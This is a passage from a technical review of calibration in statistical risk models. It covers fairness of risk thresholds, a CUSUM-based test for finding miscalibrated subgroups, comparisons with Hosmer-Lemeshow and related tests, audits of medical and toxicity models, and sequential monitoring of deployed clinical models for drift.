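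This reply is more convincing for diabetes than for detention. A patient who has an unnecessary blood test accepted it for a chance of personal benefit, whereas a defendant who is detained unnecessarily is harmed for the safety of others. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so detention largely benefits the defendant's own community. But that does not compensate the person in jail. When a decision harms some people to benefit others, accurate risk estimates are not enough to show that a single threshold is fair.

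Loi and Heitz raise a more general objection. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which usually requires that a practice make members of a socially important group worse off than others. In one of their examples, a recommendation system's scores violate sufficiency and thereby leave one group worse off, which is unfair. In another, the scores violate sufficiency but the error rates are equal and neither group is worse off, so there is no discrimination. They conclude that fairness requires sufficiency in some contexts but not others. A strongly calibrated model must satisfy sufficiency for groups defined by its covariates, so their conclusion also means that violating strong calibration is not always unfair.

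Kleinberg and colleagues give a reason to want sufficiency anyway. If the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, anyone who uses the scores has an incentive to consider group membership. This is a good reason to require calibration from a model that many doctors or judges will use, but it doesn't refute Loi and Heitz, because a score that is misleading in principle may not harm anyone in a particular use.

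The argument for a single threshold also depends on mistakes being equally harmful to everyone and on one person's treatment not affecting another's. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that neither condition holds in college admissions, where places are limited and a diverse class may benefit all its students. They simulated a college with one million applicants and places for a quarter of them, and assumed that it valued both academic preparation and diversity. Policies that satisfied any of five formal fairness criteria did worse on both goals than some unconstrained policy. The researchers therefore recommend stating the goals openly and choosing a policy that serves them, even if it sets different standards for different groups.

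Corbett-Davies and Goel also distinguish estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it. A court that knows a defendant has a 20% risk of committing a violent crime could detain the defendant, release them or offer them support. It might also set a higher threshold for detaining a single parent, because detention would harm the children too. Strong calibration would make the 20% estimate reliable, but the court would still have to justify its decision.

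## A test that searches for a miscalibrated subgroup

One badly predicted subgroup is enough to refute strong calibration, but an auditor can't check every subgroup and rarely knows which one to suspect. Feng and colleagues' test, published at AISTATS in 2024, uses machine learning on part of the audit data to guess where the model goes wrong, then checks the guess on the rest. The test determines only whether there is convincing evidence that the model's error exceeds the tolerance for some group, which takes much less data than repairing the model. Feng and colleagues audited models with a few thousand records, and say that repair methods with statistical guarantees typically need at least tens of thousands.

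### The hypothesis

The poorly calibrated subgroup consists of everyone whose predicted risk is off by more than the tolerance δ:

A_δ = {x : |p̂(x) − p0(x)| > δ}

The null hypothesis, which the auditor tries to reject, is that this subgroup makes up at most a share ε of the population:

H0: P(X in A_δ) ≤ ε

The auditor chooses δ based on how large an error must be to matter. If an error of up to five percentage points would never change a patient's treatment, a δ of 0.05 may be reasonable. Setting δ to zero makes a rejection hard to interpret, because with enough records the test will reject a model whose errors are too small to matter. In the main version of the test, ε is zero, so the null hypothesis is that the model's error is within the tolerance δ for everybody.

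The method is easiest to follow in its one-sided form, which searches only for people whose predicted risk p̂(x) is more than δ below their true risk p0(x).

### Searching in one part of the data and testing in the rest

1. Split the audit data, which must have played no part in building the model, into a training part and a test part.
2. For each training record, calculate the residual, Y − p̂(x). Train several models, such as random forests and logistic regressions, to predict the residual from the covariates. Write ĝ(x) for the prediction. A high ĝ(x) is a guess that the audited model underestimates the risk of people like x.
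3. Put the test records in order, from the highest predicted residual to the lowest.
4. Go down the list, adding (Y − p̂(x) − δ) · ĝ(x) to a running total for each record, and stop when the predicted residuals are no longer positive. (If p̂(x) + δ is above 1, use 1 instead.)
5. Find the highest value that the total reached and divide it by the number of test records. Do this for each residual model and keep the largest result, which is the test statistic.

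If the audited model is within the tolerance for everyone, then p0(x) is at most p̂(x) + δ. The average of Y − p̂(x) − δ is then zero or negative for every x, even when multiplied by positive weights. The running total may rise by chance, but on average it does not. If the model underestimates a subgroup's risk by more than δ, and a residual model places those people near the top of the list, the total rises as the auditor adds them, then levels off or falls.

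Statisticians call such a running total a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. They usually apply it to records sorted by time, to find when a process changed. Feng and colleagues sort the records by suspected error instead, so the point of change marks the edge of the subgroup.

Each term in the total is also what statisticians call a score. Suppose the true log odds were

logit p(x) = logit(p̂(x) + δ) + θ · h(x)

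where h, the "detector", equals ĝ(x) for people above some cut-off in the list and zero for everyone else. The derivative of the log-likelihood at θ = 0 is (Y − p̂(x) − δ) · h(x). A clearly positive sum therefore means that raising the predicted risks of the people the detector picks out, even beyond the tolerance, would fit the outcomes better.

The cut-off matters because a detector's power depends on the mean of this score divided by its standard deviation. Including people with small predicted residuals adds noise, and it also lowers the mean if the model is within the tolerance for them. Nobody knows the best cut-off in advance, so the test tries them all.

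### Ten records

Suppose the test part contains ten people, each with a predicted risk of 0.2, and only the first three had the event. With a tolerance of 0.05, each person contributes 0.75 times their predicted residual if they had the event and −0.25 times their predicted residual if they didn't.

| Record | Predicted residual | Outcome | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.2250 | 0.2250 |
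| 2 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.2100 | 0.4350 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.1500 | 0.5850 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.0450 | 0.5400 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.0250 | 0.5150 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.0200 | 0.4950 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.0150 | 0.4800 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.0100 | 0.4700 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.0075 | 0.4625 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.0050 | 0.4575 |

The total peaks at 0.585 after the third record, so with a single residual model the test statistic is 0.585 / 10 = 0.0585.

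### The critical value

Even for a perfect model, the highest point of the running total is usually above zero, because the auditor picks it after seeing the outcomes. Feng and colleagues allow for this by simulation. The auditor keeps the covariates, predicted risks and trained residual models, but replaces each test outcome with a simulated one that equals 1 with probability p̂(x) + δ. The auditor then repeats the search, including the choice of residual model and cut-off, and records the maximum. For a test at the 5% level, the critical value is the value that 5% of the simulated maxima exceed.

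These simulations represent the worst case that the null hypothesis allows, in which every predicted risk is too low by exactly δ. The proof compares real and simulated outcomes patient by patient, using the same random number U between 0 and 1 for both. The event happens if U is no greater than the risk. Suppose δ is 0.05 and a patient has a predicted risk of 0.2 and a true risk of 0.22, so the simulated risk is 0.25. The event happens in both cases if U is at most 0.22, only in the simulation if U is above 0.22 but no greater than 0.25, and in neither case if U is higher. The simulated outcome is therefore never lower than the real one, and since the weights are never negative, the simulated statistic is never lower either. A model within the tolerance can therefore exceed the critical value at most 5% of the time.

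For the ten records, about 2% of simulated maxima are 0.0585 or higher, so the auditor rejects the model at the 5% level. The total at the end of the list would give weaker evidence, because 3.6% of simulated final totals are at least 0.4575. Counting events alone would give almost no evidence. The predicted risks imply two events and three occurred, but three or more would occur in 32% of such samples even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

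### What the theorems guarantee

With a single split, the limit on false positives holds for any sample size, no matter how poor the residual models are, because the auditor fixes those models before looking at the test outcomes. The limit assumes that records are independent, so repeated admissions of the same patient could cause too many false positives.

A single split wastes data because the records used to train the residual models are never used in the test. In the cross-validated version, the auditor divides the data into several parts, or folds, and scores each one with residual models trained on the others, so every record is used for both training and testing. But the residual models now share training data, and each fold's outcomes help to train the models that score the other folds, so the proof for a single split no longer applies. Feng and colleagues prove that the false positive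 rate still approaches its target as the sample grows, provided that residual models trained on different samples converge to the same predictions.

In simulations where every predicted risk was too low by about the full tolerance of 0.025, the cross-validated version controlled the false positive rate at the 10% target, even in audits of 100 records. Each setting had only 100 simulations, so each estimated rate has a standard error of about three percentage points.

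A two-sided test checks for both underestimation and overestimation. It orders records by the absolute value of the predicted residual, and compares outcomes with p̂(x) + δ where the residual model predicts underestimation and p̂(x) − δ where it predicts overestimation. The worst case is harder to simulate, because two residual models may predict errors in opposite directions for the same record. The simulation therefore gives each residual model the outcome that favours its prediction. This keeps the false positive rate below the target but makes the test somewhat less likely to detect real errors.

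No theorem guarantees that the test will find a miscalibrated subgroup. The result on power is conditional: if some residual model comes close enough to the true errors, the chance of detection approaches 1 as the test part grows. Two things make detection harder, inaccuracy in the residual model and the cost of searching, which is proportional to

√( log(m(n₂ + 1)/α) / n₂ )

where m is the number of residual models, n₂ the number of test records and α the significance level. With 1,000 test records and α = 0.05, going from one residual model to ten raises this cost by only about 11%. It is therefore worth trying several kinds of model. The theorem also suggests using just enough records to train a decent residual model and keeping the rest for testing, but its constants are unknown, so it can't tell an auditor where to split.

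If no residual model finds the miscalibrated subgroup, the model being tested will probably pass, so passing does not prove calibration. In the example with four types of patient, the predicted risks for types B and D are too low by 0.1. An auditor who already knew this could use a detector that picks out exactly those patients, and would need fewer test records than one who had to search for them. For an 80% chance of rejecting the model, the auditor would need about 250 records with a tolerance of zero and about 1,000 with a tolerance of 0.05, because only half of the error exceeds the tolerance.

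To extend the test to a positive ε, Feng and colleagues propose considering only detectors that pick out more than a share ε of people. A rejection then shows that the average error, with more weight on people who have larger predicted residuals, is too large in some group bigger than ε. It doesn't show that more than a share ε of people have errors above the tolerance δ. Suppose, for example, that ε is 5%, δ is 0.05, and the model underestimates the risk of 4% of people by 0.5 and is exactly right for everybody else. The null hypothesis is true, because only 4% of people have errors above δ. But if a detector picks out those people and another 2% of the population, the average error in that group is 0.33, so with enough records the test rejects the null hypothesis.

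### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

The usual check in medicine is much simpler. Hosmer and Lemeshow proposed it in 1980. Their test sorts patients by predicted risk, cuts the list into groups, usually ten, and calculates

HL = Σ (O − E)² / V

where O is the number of events in a group, E the sum of its predicted risks and V the sum of p̂(1 − p̂). A large value means that events and predictions disagree.

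This test groups people only by their predictions, so it tests moderate calibration, and the model in the four-type example passes. *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (Janková, Shah and colleagues, 2019) notes that the test has little power to detect errors among people with the same predicted risk but different covariates.

The test has other weaknesses. It often rejects models in large samples, according to *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026). When several patients share the same covariates, reordering the data can change the p-value, as *Improving the Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test in Large Models with Replicated Trials* (2021) explains. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, applied the test to a cohort of 70,000 hospital patients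 and found that its conclusion depended on the number of groups.

Ebrahim proposes a replacement called EDGE, which keeps the groups but looks only for a few smooth patterns of error across them, such as a tilt or a bend. Adding groups therefore no longer makes these patterns harder to detect. EDGE takes half a second on 100,000 records and works well for checking the curve of event rate against predicted risk. But like the test it replaces, it groups people by predicted risk, so it would also pass the four-type model.

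A few data errors can make a test reject a correct model. In the same work, Ebrahim ran simulations with 1,000 patients and a correct model, and corrupted one covariate value as a misplaced decimal point would. The false alarm rate of Stukel's test, a respected alternative to Hosmer-Lemeshow, rose from 5% to 12%. With ten such records, it reached 63%. In a small study, Ebrahim found no such rise for BAGofT, a test described below that searches for groups where a model fits badly. An auditor who rejects a model should still check the records that led to the rejection for data errors before concluding that the model is wrong.

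### Earlier tests that predict the residuals

Training a model on the residuals is an older idea than the test by Feng and colleagues. *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models* (2015) treats model checking as a prediction problem: if any method can predict the residuals, the original model fails to capture some pattern in the data. Janková and colleagues extended this to logistic regression and related models. They train a flexible model on the residuals in one sample, then use its predictions as weights in a single sum over everyone in another sample.

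*Is a Classification Procedure Good Enough?* (Zhang, Ding and Yang, 2019) introduces BAGofT, a test that uses the training part of the data to divide people into groups where the model seems to fit badly, then calculates a Hosmer-Lemeshow-type statistic on the test part. It works for any method that estimates probabilities, and the groups can depend on covariates that the model ignores.

These tests check whether a type of model, such as a logistic regression with certain terms, suits the data, which is a slightly different question. Zhang and colleagues fit the model on the training part, so they must prevent its ordinary estimation error from causing a rejection. For parametric models, their theorem requires the test part to grow more slowly than the training part raised to the power 3/5. An auditor of a finished model can use most of the data for testing, because the model's estimation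 errors are among the faults that the audit should find.

Feng and colleagues also argue that both methods lose power when only a small subgroup is miscalibrated. A single sum over everyone mixes the subgroup with people for whom the model is accurate. Dividing people into groups can split the subgroup, and the test then doesn't combine the evidence from its parts. A running total avoids both problems because it can stop anywhere in the list.

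A newer test by Gatti again uses a single sum. It trains a second model made of boosted decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Each residual in the test part keeps its sign if the second model predicts a higher value than the audited model, and its sign is flipped if the second model predicts a lower one. If the audited model is strongly calibrated, the average of these values divided by its standard error follows a normal distribution in large samples, so the test needs no simulation. As with the test by Feng and colleagues, a poor second model reduces the power but doesn't invalidate the test.

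Gatti's results show why a tolerance is useful. On a synthetic data set of 500,000 motor insurance policies, the test rejected all seven fitted models and accepted the true one. The rejected models included a neural network and a boosted tree model whose predictions were close to the true claim rates, yet their p-values on 100,000 test records were about 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁸. Without a tolerance, the test can show that a good model is imperfect, which insurers already expect, but not whether its errors are large enough to affect prices.

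### Simulations

Feng and colleagues compared their test with five others on simulated people who each had ten covariates, drawn uniformly between −5 and 5. For most people, the log odds of the event were 0.6x₀ + 0.4x₂ + 0.2x₃. For the 9% with x₁ below −2 and x₂ above 2, the log odds were 0.2x₁. For a person with x₀ = 3, x₁ = −3, x₂ = 4 and x₃ = 0, the majority's formula would give a risk of 97%, but the true risk is 35%.

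They audited a logistic regression, which cannot represent the exception, and a random forest, which can but learns it slowly. The tolerance determined what share of people counted as poorly calibrated:

| Tolerance | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.075 | 30% | 30% |

The new test had the highest power in every setting, across 100 repetitions each. Tests that ordered or grouped people only by predicted risk, including Hosmer-Lemeshow, had the lowest. Among the tests that used residual models to search for the subgroup, those based on a weighted sum had much more power than the one based on groups, and twice as much in some settings. Choosing the best cut-off helped most in small samples, where the residual models were inaccurate and only the top of the list was informative.

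The results also support using more than one kind of residual model. A random forest usually gave the strongest evidence that an audited logistic regression was miscalibrated. But a kernel logistic regression, which can fit curves and interactions, usually did better when the audited model was itself a random forest, because a second random forest tends to miss the same patterns as the first.

The comparison is fair in that all the tests used the same kinds of residual model and the same method of setting critical values. But Feng and colleagues adapted the competing tests to their own framework instead of using the original software. The test is meant to be useful for small subgroups, but in every simulated setting the model was poorly calibrated for at least 30% of people. The simulations therefore don't show how many records an auditor would need to find a problem that affects 2% of patients.

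### A readmission model and a comment filter

Feng and colleagues then audited two models trained on real data, with a tolerance of 0.05. The first, a random forest, predicts whether patients of a public hospital in San Francisco will have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. They had the records of 88,400 patients and repeatedly drew 22,000 to train the model and 2,000 to 8,000 to audit it. The second, a neural network, predicts whether people will find an online comment toxic. They trained it on 8,000 comments from a public collection and audited it on 2,000 to 6,000 more. They ran separate tests on each model for predictions that were too high and predictions that were too low.

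The new test rejected both models more often than the other tests did. The readmission model overestimated some patients' risk, and the comment model underestimated the toxicity of some comments. Evidence of errors in the opposite directions was only moderate. Because the test limits false positives, its frequent rejections are good evidence that the models were miscalibrated. They don't directly prove the test's power, since the true risks in real data are unknown.

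A control chart plots the running total against position in the list and shows roughly how widespread the problem is. An earlier peak suggests a smaller subgroup, and a steeper slope means larger errors. For the ten records above, the peak comes 30% of the way down the list. The readmission model's chart rose briefly and then fell, which suggests that the model overestimated the risk of a small group. The comment model's chart climbed steadily, a sign of widespread errors.

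To see which covariates matter, the auditor shuffles one covariate's values among the records and measures how far the test statistic falls. In both audits the most important variable was the model's own predicted risk. The second was the patient's number of contacts with the hospital, which reflects medical and social need, in one audit, and whether a comment mentioned Black identities in the other. Ordinary variable importance instead describes how much a covariate helps the model on average, so it mostly reflects the majority.

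Neither tool identifies the subgroup exactly, so the auditor has to look further, as Feng and colleagues did in a 2023 preprint. Using a tolerance of 0.025, they audited a random forest that had been trained on 250,000 patients to predict death within one year. In the largest audits, of 8,000 patients, the test found underestimated risks in all 40 repetitions, more than five times as often as any other test. The most important variables were predicted risk and age. Separate calibration curves by age showed that the model's predictions were too low for patients under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%. The published version replaced this example with the readmission model.

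Decision trees can describe such subgroups more systematically. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses them to group patients by the calibration error of clinical models that predict death. Its minimum of 50 patients in each final group was a practical compromise between finding subgroups and finding ones that held up in validation.

### The skin cancer audit

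In 2025, Dominique and colleagues used the test to audit ADAE, a combination of 90 neural networks that won ISIC 2020, a competition to detect melanoma in images of skin lesions. The audit covered 10,982 images from the competition, 261 of them showing melanomas, and 603 images from PROVE-AI, a later study at a New York cancer centre, 95 of them showing melanomas. The researchers also audited two of the 90 networks separately, one that uses patient data, such as age and sex, and one that uses only the image.

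With a tolerance of zero, the cross-validated test rejected every model on both data sets and in both directions. The p-values were all 0.0, meaning that no simulated statistic exceeded the real one.

| Model | Images | Statistic, risk too high | Statistic, risk too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE | ISIC 2020 | 127.33 | 8.45 |
| ADAE | PROVE-AI | 9.26 | 9.51 |
| Network using only the image | ISIC 2020 | 21.15 | 14.04 |
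| Network using only the image | PROVE-AI | 10.53 | 10.24 |
| Network using patient data too | ISIC 2020 | 17.35 | 13.63 |
| Network using patient data too | PROVE-AI | 11.04 | 11.18 |

Dominique and colleagues conclude that ADAE tends to overestimate risk on the ISIC images. The test statistic there is 127.33 for overestimation and 8.45 for underestimation, which supports this, but the statistics are not comparable between data sets. They must be totals, because no single image can contribute more than 1, so they grow with the number of images. Per image, the statistic for overestimation is 0.012 on ISIC and 0.015 on PROVE-AI, and the statistic for underestimation is 0.0008 on ISIC and 0.016 on PROVE-AI.

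With a tolerance of zero, a rejection alone doesn't show that the errors are large enough to matter. The statistic gives a rough idea of their size. If the residual models were accurate, each image would contribute its squared error on average, and 0.012 per image would correspond to a typical overestimate of about 0.11. That is large when only 2.4% of the lesions are melanomas. Repeating the test with a higher tolerance, such as 0.05, would be a better check.

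Their comparison of false positives is weaker evidence, because the counts reflect how well a model ranks lesions, not whether its risks are too high. ADAE produced 3,157 false positives on the ISIC images, compared with 2,469 for the model that came second, but they set each model's threshold so that it caught 95% of melanomas. Halving all of ADAE's predicted risks would halve its threshold too, and the number of false positives would stay the same.

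Apart from predicted risk, age was the most important variable in nearly every test. The exception was the test for overestimation on the ISIC images by the network that uses patient data, where the most important recorded variable was whether the image came from Barcelona. Dominique and colleagues suggest that including patient data in training may help control errors related to age. That is plausible, but they compared only two networks, picked at random from the ensemble.

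Skin tone did not stand out as a source of miscalibration, and the authors describe ADAE as well calibrated in this respect. The sample cannot support that conclusion. The audit had no skin tone data for the ISIC images. PROVE-AI classifies skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest:

| Skin type | Lesions | Melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| I | 46 | 16 |
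| II | 333 | 57 |
| III | 202 | 19 |
| IV | 22 | 3 |
| V and VI | 0 | 0 |

With 22 lesions on type IV skin, the standard error of the event rate is about seven percentage points, so ADAE's predictions for these patients could be wrong by ten points on average without producing a clear signal. The audit provides no evidence about patients with the two darkest skin types. Dominique and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of images of darker skin and call for larger and more varied data sets.

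## Strong calibration as a criterion for detecting drift

The test in the previous section is applied once to a fixed set of records. A hospital that uses a model for years has a harder task, because patients keep arriving and their true risks may change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their calibration got worse, partly because the event rate changed and partly because the relationship between the covariates and the outcome changed. A monitor should detect such changes quickly without raising too many false alarms. Strong calibration is an attractive criterion because testing for it can reveal a change that leaves every overall measure of performance the same.

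### Statistics, control limits and alarms

A sequential monitor consists of a control limit and a statistic that the hospital updates whenever it learns another patient's outcome. When the statistic exceeds the limit, the monitor raises an alarm and a quality team looks for the cause. Even a very good monitor reacts with a delay when outcomes take time to arrive. For example, if the model predicts readmission within 30 days, the hospital may have to wait a month after discharge to learn that a patient was not readmitted.

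The usual statistic is a cumulative sum (CUSUM). Here it is computed with patients in time order, so its turning point marks when the model became miscalibrated.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.2 for each patient in a series, and the hospital accepts errors of up to 0.02. To look for underestimated risk, the hospital keeps a running total of Y − 0.2 − 0.02, where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Each patient therefore changes the total by 0.78 or −0.22. The total falls by an average of 0.02 per patient while the true risk is 0.2, but climbs by an average of 0.08 per patient if the true risk rises to 0.3.

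A total that started on the day of deployment would react slowly. After 500 patients with a true risk of 0.2, it would average −10. If the risk then rose to 0.3, it would take another 125 patients just to bring the total back to zero. The CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by considering every possible starting point τ and keeping the largest total:

C(t) = max over τ ≤ t of Σ (Yᵢ − p̂ᵢ − δ), summed over patients i = τ, …, t

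The best starting point is usually close to when the risk changed, so the statistic leaves out the uneventful period before it. To update the statistic, the hospital takes its previous value, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and adds the new patient's contribution.

Another way to follow drift is to test each time period separately. Ebrahim shows that a hospital can keep the EDGE test up to date by storing four sums for each predicted-risk group, such as the observed and expected numbers of events. If the sums accumulate from deployment, the test checks whether the model has been calibrated over the whole time since then. Ebrahim suggests restarting the sums every month or quarter so that each test covers only that period.

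### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

If a hospital reruns a familiar test every month and acts on the first rejection, its chance of a false alarm grows with each run. Each run at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct model. In Ebrahim's simulation, ten such runs raised the false alarm rate to 21%. Ten independent tests would have raised it to 40%, but the runs were not independent because each one reused the earlier records.

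One remedy is to divide the 5% among the checks. Testing at the 0.5% level each time lowered the false alarm rate to 0.030, which is safe but somewhat too cautious. The hospital also has to choose the number of checks in advance. More frequent checks make false alarms more likely. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that a daily check at the 5% level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year, even if calibration never changes.

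The control limit therefore has to allow for the whole monitoring period. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) simulated repayment outcomes for loan-risk models whose calibration slope stayed constant over 144 months. With a limit of 20, which ignored the length of the period, one monitoring statistic raised an alarm in 49% to 58% of the simulated histories. With limits set by simulation, the rate was between 3.8% and 5.4% across all the runs. In a real set of loans, the same statistic passed 20 in August 2011 but never reached the limit set by simulation.

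Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models, introduced 48 artificial shifts into streams of patient records and monitored them in windows of 1,200 patients. Raising the limit from four to eight standard deviations increased the average time to a false alarm from 12,000 patients to about 62,000. But the monitor detected 38 shifts instead of 41, and the average delay for those it detected grew from roughly 1,800 patients to 3,400. The right limit depends on how much harm a faulty model does before the monitor detects it and how many needless investigations the hospital can handle.

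### A shift that averages hide

Even a well-chosen control limit is no help if the statistic measures the wrong thing. Consider a new example with two equally common types of patient, A and B, who both receive a predicted risk of 0.2. The prediction is correct for both at first. Later, perhaps because a home nursing service closes and a new drug arrives, type A's risk rises and type B's falls:

| Patient type | Predicted risk | True risk at deployment | True risk later |
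|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Both together | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With 100 patients of each type, an average of 40 per type have the event, both before and after the change. The model was strongly calibrated before the change and is now wrong by 0.1 for everyone with this prediction, but it remains moderately calibrated.

No measure that uses only predictions and outcomes can detect this shift, however many patients the hospital records. The calibration curve, the Brier score and the score for ranking patients all depend only on how often each predicted risk occurs and how often the event follows it, and neither has changed. A monitor that tracks only the covariates will also miss the shift, because the mix of patients hasn't changed.

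Some monitors designed for calibration have this weakness. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a CUSUM for models whose initial calibration the user has verified. The CUSUM compares predictions with outcomes at each time point and signals when the predictions depart from calibration in a direction the user has specified. It can reveal that predicted risks have become too high or too extreme in general, but not that errors for two types of patient cancel out.

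A CUSUM restricted to type A detects the change easily. With a tolerance of 0.02, the total rises by 0.08 per patient on average, or about 32 over 400 patients. If their true risk were only 0.22, the highest risk the tolerance allows, the expected growth would be zero, with a standard deviation of about 8. In a CUSUM over all patients, the errors for A and B cancel, and the total falls by 0.02 per patient on average, just as it did before the shift.

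This matters because hospitals often look only at averages. According to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025), 79% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 monitored it after introducing it. But most institutions in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* had no fixed method. One physician described waiting a while and then checking whether a tool's overall performance matched the published figures. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a surveillance plan.

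### Three criteria for a readmission model

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison of monitoring criteria. The team, from the University of California, San Francisco and the FDA, included several of the developers of the test in the previous section. The paper contrasts two views of monitoring. In the first, monitoring is repeated validation, so it should track the same measures as the original validation. In the second, its purpose is to limit how many patients a faulty model affects, which puts more weight on speed and justifies a stricter criterion.

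The case study uses a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. A doctor sees the prediction and either books a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge or sends the patient home without one. For each patient, the model predicts a risk of p̂(x, 1) with an appointment and p̂(x, 0) without one. The true risks are p0(x, 1) and p0(x, 0).

Feng and colleagues assume that the hospital approved the model on the basis of its predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of patients predicted to be readmitted who are readmitted. The negative predictive value is the share of patients predicted not to be readmitted who are not. They consider three criteria, from the most lenient to the strictest:

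| Criterion | What must remain true |
|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Under each treatment, both predictive values stay above set thresholds |
| Subgroup predictive values | The same holds in each group on a list, with separate thresholds for each group |
| No over-confidence | No predicted risk is too extreme by more than δ, for any patient under either treatment |

The average criterion is the easiest to explain to doctors, because it relies on the measures the hospital used to approve the model. The subgroup criterion requires more data before monitoring starts, since the hospital has to estimate each group's predictive values to set the thresholds. Its control limit also has to account for testing several groups.

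In symbols, the over-confidence criterion is

s(x, a) · (p̂(x, a) − p0(x, a)) ≤ δ for every x, both treatments a, and at all times

where s is 1 if the predicted risk is above 0.5 and −1 if it is below. With a tolerance of 0.02, a prediction of 0.8 violates the criterion if the true risk is below 0.78, and a prediction of 0.2 violates it if the true risk is above 0.22.

Feng and colleagues describe this as a way to check strong calibration, but it checks only half of the requirement. A prediction of 0.2 is acceptable even if the true risk is 0.05, because the prediction is less extreme than the true risk. In the earlier example with four types of patient, the model's errors for types B and C violate the criterion, but its equally large errors for types A and D do not.

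Many clinical models predict only risks below 0.5, and for them the restriction means that the criterion detects only underestimated risks. In a cohort of hospital patients with diabetes that Ebrahim examined, even the tenth with the highest predicted risks of readmission averaged only 17%. In the offsetting shift, the criterion could detect the error for patients whose risk rose to 0.3 but not for those whose risk fell to 0.1. A hospital that cares about unnecessary treatment could add a second CUSUM with the signs reversed, which would require a somewhat higher control limit.

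### The CUSUM and the groups it scans

To monitor over-confidence, Feng and colleagues use the statistic

C(t) = max over τ and k of w_k · Σ [ sᵢ · (p̂ᵢ − Yᵢ) − δ ]

The sum covers patients from τ to t who belong to the set S_k. The term p̂ᵢ is patient i's predicted risk under the treatment they received, and the weight w_k allows for differences between the sets. With a tolerance of 0.02, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.2 adds 0.78 if readmitted and −0.22 otherwise. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.8 adds −0.22 if readmitted and 0.78 otherwise.

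The criterion applies to every combination of covariates, but the statistic covers only sets of patients chosen in advance, a choice the test in the previous section does not require. The study used three sets: all patients, one known subgroup, and everyone outside that subgroup. Errors in opposite directions may cancel within all three, as they do when types A and B share a set.

The monitor for subgroup predictive values searched the same three sets, so any advantage of the over-confidence criterion in this study came from what it measured within each set. The criterion compares each outcome with that patient's own predicted risk, while a predictive value compares outcomes with a fixed threshold.

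This difference matters when the mix of patients changes. Suppose half of the patients classed as unlikely to be readmitted have a risk of 0.1 and the other half have a risk of 0.4, and the model predicts both exactly. The negative predictive value is 75%. If the higher-risk half grows to 80% of these patients, the negative predictive value falls to 66% and may set off an alarm, although every prediction is still correct. The over-confidence statistic keeps falling by 0.02 per patient regardless of the mix.

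### When predictions change treatment

A useful prediction changes what doctors do, and so changes the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge it. Researchers call this performativity. Suppose a patient's readmission risk is 60% without a follow-up appointment and 40% with one, and the model predicts 60%. If doctors respond by booking appointments for all such patients, 40% will be readmitted, and the model will seem to overestimate their risk by 20 percentage points.

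Predicting a separate risk for each treatment solves only part of this problem. Doctors choose who receives each treatment partly by using the model's predictions, so those patients are not a random sample. In the earlier example, patients whose risks without an appointment were 0.1 and 0.4 were both classed as unlikely to be readmitted. Suppose there are 100 of each, and doctors send 90 of the lower-risk patients home without an appointment but only 30 of the higher-risk ones. Of these 120 patients, 81 + 18 = 99 are not readmitted, so the observed negative predictive value is 82.5%. If all 200 had gone home without an appointment, it would have been 75%.

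Such a bias can conceal drift. Suppose the hospital will accept a fall in negative predictive value from 75% to no lower than 73%, and the higher-risk patients' true risk then rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The value for all 200 patients would now be 70%, which is below the limit. But among the 120 whom doctors send home without an appointment, it is (81 + 15) / 120 = 80%, so a monitor that ignores treatment decisions would not detect the drift.

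The standard correction is inverse weighting, which weights each patient by one over the probability of receiving the treatment they received. The 81 lower-risk patients then count as 81 / 0.9 = 90 and the 15 higher-risk patients as 15 / 0.3 = 50. The total is 140 out of 200, the correct 70%.

Inverse weighting works only if every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment, a condition called positivity. If doctors never send a certain kind of patient home without an appointment, weighting cannot be used to estimate what would have happened to those patients without one. Feng and colleagues note that positivity is more likely to fail the more accurate the model is. When doctors choose the treatments, the hospital must also estimate the probability of each treatment during a preliminary period after deployment, and then watch for changes in doctors' habits.

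Even when positivity holds, small treatment probabilities make the statistic noisy. In the weighted CUSUM for the negative predictive value, with a threshold of 0.75, a patient predicted not to be readmitted adds 0.75 if they did not receive the treatment being checked. If they had a 5% chance of receiving it, received it and were not readmitted, they add 0.75 − 1/0.05 = −19.25, which cancels the contributions of about 26 patients who received the other treatment.

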